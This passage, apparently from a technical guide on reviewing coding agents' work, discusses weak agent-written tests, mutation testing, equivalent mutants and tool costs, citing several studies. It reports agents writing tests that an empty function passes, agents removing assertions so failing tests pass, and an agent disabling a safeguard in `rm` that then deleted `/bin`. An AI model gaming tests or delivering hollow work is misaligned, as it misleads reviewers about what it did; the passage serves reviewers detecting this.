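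Disabling code and then running the tests can be dangerous. While shrinking `rm`, the command that deletes files, Blade removed a check that stops `rm` from going into parent folders, and then ran the tests. The damaged program deleted the system's `/bin` folder, which holds basic commands, and the run crashed. The run was inside a container, a disposable, isolated environment.

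## Why tests written by coding agents can check too little

When a coding agent writes the tests as well as the code, it chooses which situations to test and which results to accept. A function that does nothing can then pass for several different reasons. The four tests below all pass if the agent delivers `return 0` as the whole session function. They share this setup:

```python
now = datetime(2026, 12, 1)
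old = Session(last_seen=now - timedelta(days=45))
recent = Session(last_seen=now - timedelta(days=2))
```

### Four tests that an empty function passes

The simplest weak test has no assertion:

```python
def test_runs():
    delete_stale_sessions([old, recent], now)
```

This test fails only if the function crashes. It would pass even if the function body were empty, which the `is not None` check in the agent's original test would have caught.

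Another test has assertions, but almost any result satisfies them:

```python
def test_plausible_result():
    sessions = [old, recent]
    result = delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now)
    assert result >= 0
    assert len(sessions) <= 2
```

The assertions would fail only if the function returned a negative number or added sessions, so a function that returns 0 and leaves both sessions in the list passes. A reviewer skimming the test could miss this because it checks both the count and the list, as a good test would.

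A mock can also replace the very function that the test is supposed to check:

```python
def test_with_mock():
    with patch("cleanup.delete_stale_sessions", return_value=1):
        result = cleanup.delete_stale_sessions([old, recent], now)
    assert result == 1
```

Here `patch`, from Python's standard library, temporarily replaces the function in `cleanup.py` with a mock that always returns 1. The real function never runs, so the test only checks that the mock returns 1. This is easy to see in a four-line test, but much harder when the replacement happens in a shared setup file.

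In the last test, the assertions are fine and the scenario is the problem:

```python
def test_keeps_recent_session():
    sessions = [recent]
    result = delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now)
    assert result == 0
    assert sessions == [recent]
```

An empty function would pass both assertions, because it returns 0 and leaves the recent session alone. The assertions are exact, and they would catch a function that deletes every session, but they don't check that the function deletes anything. A test checking that a pinned session survives would have the same weakness. Tests that something should *not* happen are worth having, as long as another test covers a case where it should.

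### Searching for assertion patterns

The cheapest way to look for weak tests is to search their text. Banik and colleagues sort changes to test files into eight categories, according to the assertions in the added lines. The examples here apply their definitions to the session function:

| Rating | What the added lines contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | No assertion | `delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now)` |
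| Weak | Only checks that a value exists | `assert result is not None` |
| Weak | Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | `assert result` |
| Weak | Only checks on how the code called a mock | `database.delete.assert_called_once()` |
| Weak | Only a comparison with saved earlier output | `snapshot.assert_match(result)` |
| Strong | A comparison with a value | `assert result == 1` |
| Strong | A check for an error, a type or an item in a collection | `assert recent in sessions` |
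| Strong | At least two different strong kinds | Both of the above |

A text search can overrate or underrate an assertion. By these definitions, `assert result >= 0` is strong because it compares a value. `assert is_expired(old)` is weak, even though it fully checks the answer for that session if the function can only return true or false.

### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller proposed a stricter form of coverage in 2011, which counts a line only if it helped to produce something that an assertion examined:

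checked coverage = lines that ran and influenced an assertion ÷ all executable lines

To calculate it, a tool records how values pass from line to line during the test, then works backwards from each assertion.

Suppose a test calls the session function with one old and one recent session and asserts only that the result is 1. All six lines run, and five of them affect the result. `removed = 0`, `removed += 1` and `return removed` produce the number, and the loop and the age comparison control when the addition happens. `sessions.remove(session)` doesn't affect the result, because the loop goes through a copy of the list. Checked coverage is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, and the line that deletes sessions is unchecked. Adding an assertion about the list would bring checked coverage to 100%.

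Banik and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Hossain, Dwyer and colleagues found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code that mature test suites execute and the share they check.

However, checked coverage does not measure how strict an assertion is. If `assert result == 1` were changed to `assert result is not None`, the same five lines would influence the assertion and the score would stay at 83%.

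### The gap between coverage and mutation score

Mutation testing does take the strictness of an assertion into account. Jain and colleagues (2023) combined it with coverage in a measure they call the oracle gap:

oracle gap = coverage − mutation score

A large gap between coverage and mutation score means that the tests run the code but miss many of the faults planted in it. The agent's original session test had 100% coverage but killed only one of five mutants, a gap of 80 percentage points. The tests from the MutGen experiments with full coverage and a 4% mutation score had a gap of 96 points.

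A small gap is a good sign only if coverage is high, since a file with 10% coverage and a 10% mutation score has no gap. The mutation score also has to include mutants that no test reached. Otherwise, a half-covered file whose tests kill every mutant they reach would score 100% and have a gap of −50 percentage points.

Here is how the four weak tests do on each measure, using the same five mutants as before and running each test alone:

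| Test | Pattern search | Coverage | Checked coverage | Mutation score | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Weak | 100% | 0% | 20% | 80 points |
| Almost any result passes | Strong | 100% | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| Mock replaces the function | Strong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Nothing to delete | Strong | 67% | 33% | 20% | 47 points |

The pattern search misses three of the four. Checked coverage gives a perfect score to the test with the loosest assertions. The test with the mock has no oracle gap because the real function never runs. Ordinary coverage exposes that test unless another test runs the function.

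### Assertions in agents' pull requests

Banik and colleagues ran their pattern search on 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025. They combined all of a pull request's changes to one test file into a single patch, which gave 86,156 patches. Of these, 80.2% had only weak checks or no checks.

That figure overstates the problem because it measures patches, not whole test files. If an agent renames a function and updates an import in a test file full of good assertions, the patch contains no assertion and counts as weak. Such edits are common. Goel and colleagues examined 11,640 blocks of test changes by more recent agents and found that 10% only changed imports and another 15% changed helper functions or shared setup.

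New test files avoid this problem because the patch is the whole file. The share of new files with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code, so even the best agent left a third without one. Codex produced 65% of the pull requests in the study, so the overall figure largely reflects one product as it was in 2025.

Agents included a strong check somewhat less often when building a feature (18.2% of test patches) than when fixing a bug (25.6%) or when the task was about tests (24.9%). A hollow implementation is also most likely to go unnoticed in a feature, because no older tests cover the new behaviour.

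Developers merged 72.6% of the pull requests that had only weak checks and 59.7% of those with at least two kinds of strong check. The pull requests with stronger checks were much larger and came from more popular projects. After adjusting for such differences, Banik and colleagues found that the odds of a merge were 1.28 times as high with the stronger checks. Reviewers may therefore value better tests, although the study can't show that the tests caused the merges.

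### Do people forget assertions more often?

Banik and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison. Milanese and colleagues compared merged Java pull requests within the same repositories and found that agents did slightly better than people. They counted a test as having an oracle if its own code contained an assertion, a check on a mock or a declaration that it expects an exception. Of the tests added by agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of those added by human pull requests. After adjusting for repository and test length, the odds of having an oracle were 1.71 times as high for the agent-supported tests (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.26).

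The difference is tiny in a typical pull request, where the model predicts that more than 99% of new tests in both groups have an oracle. Tests without an oracle are concentrated in a small number of pull requests. Some of them may still be good tests, since the count ignores assertions inside helper methods. People's tests call helpers slightly more often than agents' tests do (24.8% against 20.6%), which could account for part of the agents' lead.

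Agents also seem to write about as many assertions per test as people do. Among tests of the same length with at least one assertion, the average was 2.39 for agents and 2.36 for people. When agents edited existing tests, they added or rewrote an assertion more often than people did (23.5% against 19.6%).

More worryingly, agents may get a failing test to pass by removing its checks. Milanese and colleagues found that 0.79% of the existing tests edited in agent-supported pull requests lost all their checks, compared with 0.49% in human pull requests. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those it happened far more often with agents than with people. Some of the edits may only have moved the checks into a helper. The researchers decline to conclude that either group weakens tests more often.

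This is good evidence that agents rarely omit assertions in Java code that developers accept. It is weaker evidence of the assertions' quality, because checking that a result exists counts as an oracle just as checking its exact value does. However, Milanese and colleagues report that Alves and Teixeira found assertion quality broadly similar in AI and human pull requests.

### Testing the tests with a no-op

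*SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from Scale AI, measures more directly whether agents' tests can detect missing work. In 90 of its tasks, an agent receives a working code base and a description of behaviour to test. The agent's tests must pass on the working code, then fail when the benchmark replaces the relevant code with a no-op.

The agent must also submit an accurate list of the tests it added, and its tests must pass a language model's check against a list of cases that experienced engineers thought the tests should cover.

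In May 2026, GPT-5.4 in Codex had the best score, 44.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.3% in a minimal agent program and 38.5% in Claude Code. Agents passed the no-op check more often than they passed the list of required cases, so these scores don't mean that most of the agents' tests miss a no-op. The scores are several months old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. On a sample of 30 tasks, each version of Claude Opus from August 2025 to April 2026 improved on the one before, so today's agents probably do better.

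The earlier example, in which the no-op happened to return the value a test expected, comes from paperless-ngx, an open-source document archiver that can fetch documents from a mailbox. Its function `handle_mail_rule` applies a user's rule to incoming messages, for example by marking them as read or moving them. The benchmark replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`.

GPT-5.4 had chosen to test what happens when the messages have already been seen, so there is nothing for the function to do. In simplified form, its test made these checks:

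```python
assert result == 0
assert call_count == 0
assert len(messages) == 2
```

All three checks are exact, but they would also pass if the function did nothing, because it would return 0, make no calls and leave the two messages where they are. A pattern search would rate the test as strong, and coverage would look fine because the test runs the function.

The reference solution tests cases where the mailbox should change. When the function marks unread messages as read, the call count should rise from 0 to 2. When it deletes messages, the mailbox should shrink from three messages to one. Another test moves messages between folders. With the no-op in place, nothing changes, so these assertions fail.

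The lists of required cases also showed that agents usually tested what a function should do, but rarely what it should leave unchanged or must not do. If the only test of the session function checks that an old session is deleted, a function that deletes every session will pass.

More tests didn't necessarily help. *SWE Atlas* found that better models wrote fewer tests, aimed at more specific gaps.

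### How many planted faults agents' tests catch

Goel and colleagues (whose study of unneeded code the previous section described) also ran ordinary mutation testing on agents' patches. They used one patch for each of 271 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, planted 1,962 small faults in the code the agents had changed, and ran several groups of tests:

| Tests | Mutants killed | 95% confidence interval |
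|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | 41.1–50.1% |
| Only the tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 63.7–72.5% |
| The whole test files after the agent's edits | 79.7% | 76.2–83.1% |
| The benchmark's own task tests | 77.1% | 73.6–80.5% |

The agents' tests clearly did useful work. They caught far more than the existing tests, which predate the change.

The agents' tests do about as well as the task tests when whole files are compared. This comparison is fairer than the one that gives the agents' tests 68.1% and the task tests 77.1%, because the task tests include existing tests as well as new ones. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the task tests missed.

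The agents' tests were much weaker in blocks that the task tests had marked as unneeded, killing 31.2% of mutants there compared with 73.2% in needed blocks. The task tests also killed 31.2% in the unneeded blocks, but a low score is expected from tests that still pass when the whole block is removed. The agents' figure matters more to a reviewer because when an agent adds behaviour beyond the request, its own tests will probably not check that behaviour well.

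These results come from favourable conditions. Every patch had already solved its task, and the researchers included only patches that changed tests as well as code. Unfinished work, or work without tests, would presumably do worse.

### Tests that nobody saw fail

A simple way to find out whether a test can fail is to run it before making the change. If a bug-fix test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, it detects at least that bug.

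Agents seldom do this. Goel and colleagues examined 5,439 patches that changed tests and found a record of such a failing and then passing run in only 8.7%. The rate was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. In 52% of the patches, the agent wrote all its tests after its last necessary change to the code. A test without this record isn't necessarily weak, but nobody has seen it fail for the right reason.

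This check proves less for a new function. Before `delete_stale_sessions` exists, any test that calls it will crash, so even the agent's original test would go from failing to passing once the agent adds `return 0`. Running the test against an empty version of the function is more informative than running it with no function.

### Do agents use too many mocks?

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents introduced a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and this method was correct for 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand.

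Part of this difference may come from the kinds of changes agents make to tests rather than from a preference for mocks. Milanese and colleagues found that agents add tests more often and modify them less often than people do, and a commit that adds a test has more reason to introduce a new mock than one that adjusts an existing test. When they compared individual new tests of the same length in the same Java repository, they detected no difference between agents and people in how often the tests created mocks. However, the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.61 to 1.19) and excludes mocks shared by several tests.

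Neither study counts how often a mock replaces the code under test. Most mocks replace something else, such as a database, and used well they can make a test stricter. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, give the example of a function that charges a card and tries up to three times if the bank doesn't respond. In Python, their test would look roughly like this:

```python
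def test_charge():
    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError(), True, True]
    assert charge(bank, "card-001", 150) is True
    assert bank.authorize.call_count == 2
```

The mock bank times out once and then approves every request. A correct function calls the bank twice and stops after the first approval. A faulty one requests authorization a third time. Both return `True`, so only the last assertion catches the fault. It would also catch a hollow function that returns `True` without contacting the bank. Banik and colleagues would rate a test weak if it checked only calls to a mock, but counting that category and snapshot comparisons as strong changes their overall figure by less than one percentage point.

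Ning and colleagues removed everything to do with mocks from 165 sets of tests for Java and Python code and asked AI systems to fill it in again. They ran the model DeepSeek-v4-pro alone and inside three coding agents, which could run the tests and correct their work. On the Java tasks, the share of tests that ran and passed rose from 44.1% for the model alone to between 71.2% and 88.7% with the agents.

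The checks on the mocks didn't improve in the same way. The researchers compared them with the reference tests, using a score that falls when a system leaves out a check or adds one that doesn't match. On Java, the model alone scored 70.1%, and the agents scored between 57.5% and 67.2%. A check that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, and the agents sometimes ran out of time, which lowers their scores. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an agent that can run its tests finds out immediately when one fails, but not when one passes without checking enough.

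### How the results fit together

Studies have found that 80% of agents' test patches are weak, that 94% of their new tests have an oracle, and that their tests catch 68% of planted faults. These findings can all be true because the studies count different things. Suppose an agent's pull request updates an import in four old test files and adds one new file with three good tests. Four of the five patches (80%) are weak by Banik and colleagues' method, and all three new tests have an oracle by Milanese and colleagues' method. Those three tests might well kill most of the mutants in the new code.

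The samples also differ. Banik and colleagues included pull requests that developers rejected, and their data end in July 2025. Milanese and colleagues looked only at merged Java code, and 40% of their agent-supported pull requests date from March and April 2026. Goel and colleagues used mostly newer models and only patches that worked. Each difference would tend to make the later results look better, and some of the improvement is probably real.

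The import example can't explain the low figures for new test files, however, and the results from *SWE Atlas* suggest why counting assertions makes tests look better than they are. Agents nearly always write assertions now, but the three exact assertions GPT-5.4 wrote about the mailbox couldn't detect an empty function because of the situation it chose to test. Text searches can't detect this weakness, and neither can a reviewer who checks only that each test ends in a sensible-looking assertion.

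## False alarms: survivors that reveal no gap

A surviving mutant shows only that one run of the tests didn't detect one change. Sometimes no test could have detected the change, or nobody would want a test that did. A reviewer who treats every survivor as a sign of missing work may spend most of the review on code that is fine.

### Mutants that no test can kill

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program for every input. Suppose the website also needs to count how many sessions users have pinned:

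```python
def count_pinned(sessions):
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(sessions):
        if sessions[i].pinned:
            count += 1
        i += 1
    return count
```

A mutation tool changes `<` to `!=` in a loop that runs while `i` is less than the length of a list of sessions. Since `i` starts at 0 and rises by one each time, and the length never changes, `i` always reaches exactly that length. Both versions of the loop stop there and return the same number for every list of sessions.

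The same edit would be killable if the loop also removed sessions. With one session in the list, the loop would remove it, leaving the length at 0 and `i` at 1. The original would stop because 1 is not less than 0, but the mutant would continue and crash. You therefore can't judge a mutant from the edited line alone. *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2010) describes a mutant in XStream, a library that converts Java objects to XML, that was equivalent only because of a condition elsewhere in the program.

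*Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) sorts 215 equivalent mutants from Java projects by why the change can't cause a failure. In 67%, as in the loop above, the changed code never makes the program's state wrong. In 31% it does, but the wrong state can't affect the output. For example, a variable starts at 1 instead of 0, but the program overwrites it before reading it. The other 2% are in code that can never run.

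No general procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. To see why, let `mystery` stand for any program that cannot crash:

```python
def answer():
    mystery()
    return 1
```

The mutant returns 2. If `mystery` eventually finishes, a test that expects 1 kills the mutant. If `mystery` runs forever, neither version returns, so the mutant is equivalent. A procedure that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Schuler and Zeller cite a 1982 paper by Budd and Angluin for the result about mutants. Tools can still recognise many equivalent mutants.

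### How many survivors are equivalent

Schuler and Zeller examined 20 survivors from each of seven Java programs, all in code that the tests ran. They called a mutant killable only if they could write a test that killed it, and equivalent if they concluded from reading the code that the mutation had no effect on the result. Of the 140 survivors, 63 (45%) were equivalent, and the share ranged from 25% to 70% across programs. Each judgement took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes. A smaller, earlier study, *The Impact of Equivalent Mutants* by Grün, Schuler and Zeller (2009), found that 8 of 20 mutants in one program were equivalent, at about 15 minutes per mutant.

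Kushigian and colleagues judged 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and found a much lower rate. Among the survivors in code that the tests ran, 8% to 24% were equivalent, depending on the project. The work took more than 160 hours, or about five minutes per mutant.

The two studies used different programs and mutation operators, and their tests also differed in strength. Equivalent mutants always survive, so their share of the survivors grows as the tests kill more of the other mutants. Kushigian and colleagues give the example of a project where 5% of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80%, which makes a quarter of the survivors equivalent. If the tests killed 90%, half of the survivors would be equivalent. The tests in the older study killed 63% to 91% of the mutants they reached, compared with 52% to 83% in the newer one, which probably explains some of the difference between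 the studies' results. A team with good tests can expect a larger share of its survivors to be false alarms.

Simple rules can remove some equivalent mutants before anyone sees them. Kushigian and colleagues wrote ten such rules, including one for Java loops like the loop in `count_pinned`. The rules detected 63 of the 215 known equivalent mutants (29%).

### How well language models recognise them

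Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, gave language models pairs consisting of an original function and a mutant. They used 3,302 pairs in Java and 1,088 in C, half for training and half for testing. The best results came from fairly small models that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on labelled pairs. GPT-4, which they only prompted, did far worse:

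| Model | Language | Precision | Recall | Equivalent mutants recognised | Killable mutants called equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | Java | 94.3% | 81.8% | 160 of 249 | 9 of 1,401 |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | C | 90.9% | 92.3% | 438 of 453 | 11 of 91 |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | Java | 67.4% | 53.8% | 23 of 249 | 24 of 1,401 |

Shu and colleagues calculated precision and recall separately for equivalent and killable mutants, then averaged each measure across the two groups, so the percentages don't show which mistakes a model made. The counts in the last two columns follow from their percentages and the size of each test set.

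CodeT5+ had the higher recall, but it mislabeled about one in eight of the killable C mutants as equivalent. UniXCoder missed more than a third of the equivalent Java mutants but mislabeled fewer than one in a hundred of the killable ones, which makes it the safer filter for someone looking for omissions. About half of the mutants that GPT-4 labeled equivalent were killable.

The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of what today's models can do when prompted. The fine-tuned models may do worse on unfamiliar code, because their training and test pairs came from the same programs. They were also given only one function at a time, which wouldn't have been enough to judge the XStream mutant.

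Another approach is to have a model try to kill the mutant and call it equivalent if it gives up. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, tested this on Python projects with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It had up to ten rounds in which to form a hypothesis about the mutant, run an experiment and write a test. Most of the mutants that it failed to kill and declared equivalent were not. Stronger models will presumably give up less often, but a failed attempt still isn't proof. (Meta also filters out equivalent mutants with a language model, as a later section describes.)

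### What a wrong "equivalent" verdict costs

If a filter lets an equivalent mutant through, somebody spends a few minutes on it and finds nothing wrong. Removing a killable mutant is much worse, because nobody then looks at it. Suppose the mutant without `sessions.remove(session)` survives the agent's weak test and a model labels it equivalent. The reviewer then never learns that no test checks whether the function deletes anything.

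Even a correct verdict can hide an omission. Suppose the request was to let the caller choose the age limit, and the agent delivers this:

```python
def delete_stale_sessions(sessions, now, max_age=30):
    limit = timedelta(days=max_age)
    removed = 0
    for session in list(sessions):
        if now - session.last_seen > timedelta(days=30):
            sessions.remove(session)
            removed += 1
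    return removed
```

The function calculates `limit` but never uses it, so a mutant that changes `days=max_age` to `days=max_age + 1` is equivalent, and a perfect filter would remove it. But the mutant is equivalent because the agent forgot to connect the new setting. When a filter removes a mutant of newly delivered code because the change makes no difference, a reviewer should ask what that code is for.

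### Mutants that are not worth killing

A test can sometimes kill a mutant and still be a bad test. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, call a mutant unproductive if it is trivially equivalent or if a test that killed it wouldn't improve the suite. Their examples include:

| Code | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log message about network speed | `bytes/time` becomes `bytes+time` | A wrong number in the log |
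| Cache lookup | Removed | The same answers, more slowly |
| Pause | `sleep(100)` becomes `sleep(200)` | A longer wait |
| Initial capacity of a list | 64 becomes 16 | Different use of memory |

A test could catch a mutant that changes a list's initial capacity by asserting that the list starts with room for 64 items. But the test would then fail whenever somebody tuned that number, even though nothing had broken. Before Google began filtering out mutants like these, its developers classified 85% of the mutants they were shown as unproductive.

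Whether such a mutant is harmless depends on what the developer asked for. If they wanted a slow function made faster, the cache is what they asked for, and a cache that no test checks may not work at all. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a similar case in Sat4j, a library for solving logic problems. Sixty-eight tests ran `learn`, a function that speeds up the solver, and none failed when its body was removed, because the answers stayed the same. The lead developer considered this a serious gap and added a harder problem on which the optimisation made a visible difference.

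### Which pseudo-tested functions developers wanted to test

Vera-Pérez and colleagues also asked lead developers to judge pseudo-tested functions in video calls. The calls covered a random quarter of these functions in Sat4j and Spoon, a tool for analysing Java code, and all 13 in the smaller AuthzForce. The developers could see the code, the replacement bodies and the relevant tests.

| Project | Functions reviewed | Worth more testing |
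|---|---|---|
| AuthzForce | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Sat4j | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Spoon | 53 | 16 (30%) |
| Total | 101 | 30 (just under 30%) |

The calls took 3 hours and 21 minutes in total, about two minutes per function. That is much faster than the equivalence judgements, partly because the developers knew their own code and partly because the question was easier.

The developers saw no need for better tests of functions that a tool had generated, that formatted debugging messages, that few people used or that seemed too simple to get wrong. They wanted better tests for core features, widely used code and functions that validate input. When a function met criteria on both sides, the developers relied on their knowledge of the project to decide.

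The 70% they turned down are false alarms only for someone deciding where to add tests. One reason for leaving a function alone was that it was a placeholder, written because Java requires a class to provide every function in an interface it implements. The developer of a mature project knows that such a placeholder is deliberate, but in an agent's pull request, an identical function could be work the agent left undone.

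### How Google filters mutants before review

Google's mutation system shows survivors as comments beside the code under review. Petrović and colleagues describe how it narrows them down:

1. It considers only lines that the change adds or edits and that at least one test runs.
2. It skips code that its rules mark as uninteresting, such as logging, time limits, configuration flags, cache lookups and monitoring counters.
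3. It creates at most one mutant in each remaining line and runs the tests.
4. It picks survivors at random, up to seven times the number of files in the change.

In a sample of 5,000 changes, creating every possible mutant gave a median of 820 per change. Allowing only one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and also skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7.

On each comment, a reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a better test, and anyone involved can click "Not useful". The team that runs the system reads the complaints and writes a new rule by hand when a whole class of mutants seems pointless. There are now more than a hundred rules. The system also uses the feedback to favor operators that have produced useful survivors in similar code.

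Petrović and colleagues estimate that the early rules for logging, timing and flags raised the share of useful mutants from about 15% to 80%. Later rules brought it to 89%. These figures cover only mutants on which a developer clicked "Please fix", which counts as useful, or "Not useful". Developers clicked on only 66,798 (3%) of the roughly 2.1 million mutants they saw. The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but the share of useful mutants may be different among those that nobody clicked.

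Some of the rules match names, so they can hide useful mutants. One skips any call to a function whose name starts with "log". When the team checked 100 pieces of code that this rule had marked, 99 were rightly skipped and the other was of marginal interest. But in another team's code, the same rule could also skip calls to a function named `login`, which lets users in. Petrović and colleagues accept losing some useful mutants because the system has far more than it can show, and developers would stop using it if most of the ones it showed were useless. Someone checking an agent's work for omissions has less reason to accept that loss.

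### Whether developers' tests improved

In their study of Google's bug fixes, Petrović and colleagues also examined whether seeing mutants changes how developers test. They compared 446,604 files containing nearly 15 million mutants with files from projects that showed developers only coverage. For each file, they counted how many earlier changes had a reported mutant.

As that count rose, developers changed more blocks of test code along with the file (rank correlation 0.90). For files with only coverage reports, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.24). New mutants also became less likely to survive as the count rose (−0.50), and reviewers asked for fixes to a smaller share of them (−0.34). Developers therefore seem to have written tests that caught later mutants as well as those they had already seen.

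Teams chose whether to use the system, so this was not a randomised experiment. Petrović and colleagues found that neither larger code changes nor a push for higher coverage explained the result. The improving filter may explain part of the fall in survival, since the system stopped creating mutants in logging code, and those tend to survive. The 0.90 describes averages over many files, so the count may predict little about any single file.

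### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs of the same code and fails on others, perhaps because it depends on timing or random data. If it happens to fail while the tool is running a mutant, the tool records a kill. *FlakiMe* (2019) points out that the chance of a false kill is the chance that the test flakes.

A small amount of flakiness can hide several gaps. Suppose a suite has ten flaky tests that each fail at random in 2% of runs. The chance that at least one fails on a given mutant is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Of 30 mutants that should survive, the tool would report five or six as killed.

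A flaky test can also produce a false survivor. If a test picks a random session age and kills the `>=` mutant only when the age is exactly 30 days, the mutant will usually survive. That survivor is only partly a false alarm, because the test would usually miss the same fault in the real code.

Running the tests several times on the unchanged code before mutating it exposes most flaky tests. Straubinger and colleagues ran each set of tests 100 times and dropped any test that failed, but a test that fails on average once in a hundred runs still has a 37% chance of passing all 100. It also helps to repeat a failing test on the mutant and count a kill only if the test fails again.

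### Filtering 30 survivors

The following numbers are invented. A tool creates 200 mutants of an agent's change, and the tests kill 170. Of the 30 survivors, 8 are equivalent, 14 are killable but harmless, and 8 reveal real gaps in the tests, so the precision of the list is low:

precision = real gaps shown ÷ survivors shown = 8 ÷ 30 = 27%

Three filters, each stricter than the last, would change the list like this:

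| Filter | Equivalent left | Harmless left | Real gaps left | Precision | Gaps missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 | 8 | 27% | 0 |
| Cautious | 3 | 5 | 8 | 50% | 0 |
| Broad | 1 | 2 | 7 | 70% | 1 |
| Aggressive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 4 |

The cautious filter removes 14 survivors, none of which reveals a real gap. The aggressive filter has the best precision, but it misses half of the gaps. It removes five more survivors than the broad filter, which saves the reviewer 25 minutes at five minutes per survivor, but three of those five reveal real gaps.

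In practice, a team doesn't know the values in the last column, because nobody examines the mutants the filter removes. The team can estimate them by checking a random sample of those mutants. Running the tool on code the team already trusts shows how many alarms to expect when nothing is missing. Goel and colleagues calibrated block reversal in a similar way, using developers' own patches.

A filter can also rank survivors instead of discarding any. Schuler and Zeller ranked surviving mutants by how many other functions each one caused to run a different number of times. Among survivors with any such effect, 93% of the top-ranked quarter were killable, compared with 55% of all survivors. The ranking failed completely on the Commons Lang library, where several equivalent mutants switched off a cache. The program then created new objects on every call, which affected many functions without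 changing any result.

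## Running time and ways to reduce it

Mutation testing can require running the tests once for every mutant, and Trail of Bits considers slow runs the biggest obstacle to its wider use.

### Working out the cost

total time = one run on the unchanged code + number of mutants × (build time + test time per mutant)

Suppose a project's tests take 90 seconds, a tool generates 2,000 mutants, and the language needs no separate build. Leaving out the initial run, the time on one machine depends on which tests run and how much code the tool mutates:

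| What runs | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every test on every mutant | 2,000 × 90 s | 50 hours |
| Only the tests that reach each mutant, averaging 3 s | 2,000 × 3 s | 1.7 hours |
| The same, but only for the 60 mutants in one change | 60 × 3 s | 3 minutes |

The initial run adds 90 seconds, which matters only in the last row. In compiled languages, the builds can take longer than the tests. If each mutant needed a five-second build, the times in the last two rows would rise to 4.4 hours and 8 minutes, respectively.

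More machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total work. Twenty-five machines would finish the 50-hour run in a little over two hours, but each has to start up and build the program for itself. The cargo-mutants manual suggests at least ten mutants per machine, so a change with 60 mutants justifies six machines at most.

### What coverage costs

In *SlipCover*, Altmayer Pizzorno (2023) measured a median overhead of 180% for coverage.py, the usual Python tool, which would stretch the 90-second run to about four minutes. SlipCover, a faster alternative, added only 5%.

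Coverage.py has since become much faster by using a newer monitoring feature of Python. Batchelder reports in *Coverage.py with sys.monitoring* that the overhead with this feature is often below 5%, and in *Three releases, one new organization* that Coverage.py uses it by default from Python 3.14. Switching to it cut a test run with coverage for Python's package index from 58 seconds to 27, according to Willison's *Making PyPI's test suite 81% faster*.

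When Batchelder introduced the faster method, it couldn't yet record which tests ran each line. Mutation tools, unlike plain coverage reports, need that information to choose tests for each mutant.

### Running fewer tests on each mutant

In the worked example, choosing tests by coverage reduces running time the most, from 50 hours to 1.7. Jansen's *Announcing Stryker 4.0* reports a smaller reduction for real JavaScript projects, usually 40% to 60%. The reduction shrinks as each test runs more of the code. If most tests start the whole application, nearly every test reaches nearly every mutant, so few tests can be skipped.

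The method has trouble with code that runs when a file loads. Suppose the session function took its age limit from a constant at the top of the file:

```python
MAX_AGE = timedelta(days=30)
```

Python calculates this value once, typically before any test starts, so coverage doesn't link the line to a particular test. Stryker calls a mutant of such a line static and runs the whole suite on it. In Stryker's own code, 255 static mutants were 8% of the total but took an estimated 83% of the testing time, according to Jansen in *StrykerJS v6.0*. A setting skips all static mutants, on the grounds that constants are usually less interesting. Here it would skip the 30-day limit, which is one of the developer's requirements.

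Other tools choose tests more crudely. By default, cargo-mutants runs only the tests in the package that contains the mutant, so a mutant that only tests in another package would catch survives and becomes a false alarm.

The tools from Trail of Bits can run a few fast tests first and then the full suite on the mutants that survive. This removes such false alarms but adds running time. If nine of the 60 mutants in the example survived the fast tests, running the full suite on them would add 13.5 minutes.

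### Building the program once

A tool can put all the mutants into one build and switch them on one at a time, as PseudoSweep does with deleted statements. Jansen estimates that this made Stryker 20% to 70% faster, with the largest gains in projects with slow builds.

One mutant that doesn't compile would break the shared build for all the others. Stryker avoids this in TypeScript by turning off type checking, and an optional check discards mutants that the compiler would have rejected.

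Stryker can also keep the program loaded between mutants, but it starts a new process for each static mutant. Otherwise, the program would already have calculated the original value of `MAX_AGE` before Stryker switched on the mutant, and the mutant would survive no matter how good the tests were.

### Making fewer mutants

Random sampling is the simplest way to reduce the number of mutants, and it works well for estimating the mutation score. If the score for all 2,000 mutants is 70%, a random sample of 200 will usually give a score within about six percentage points of 70%.

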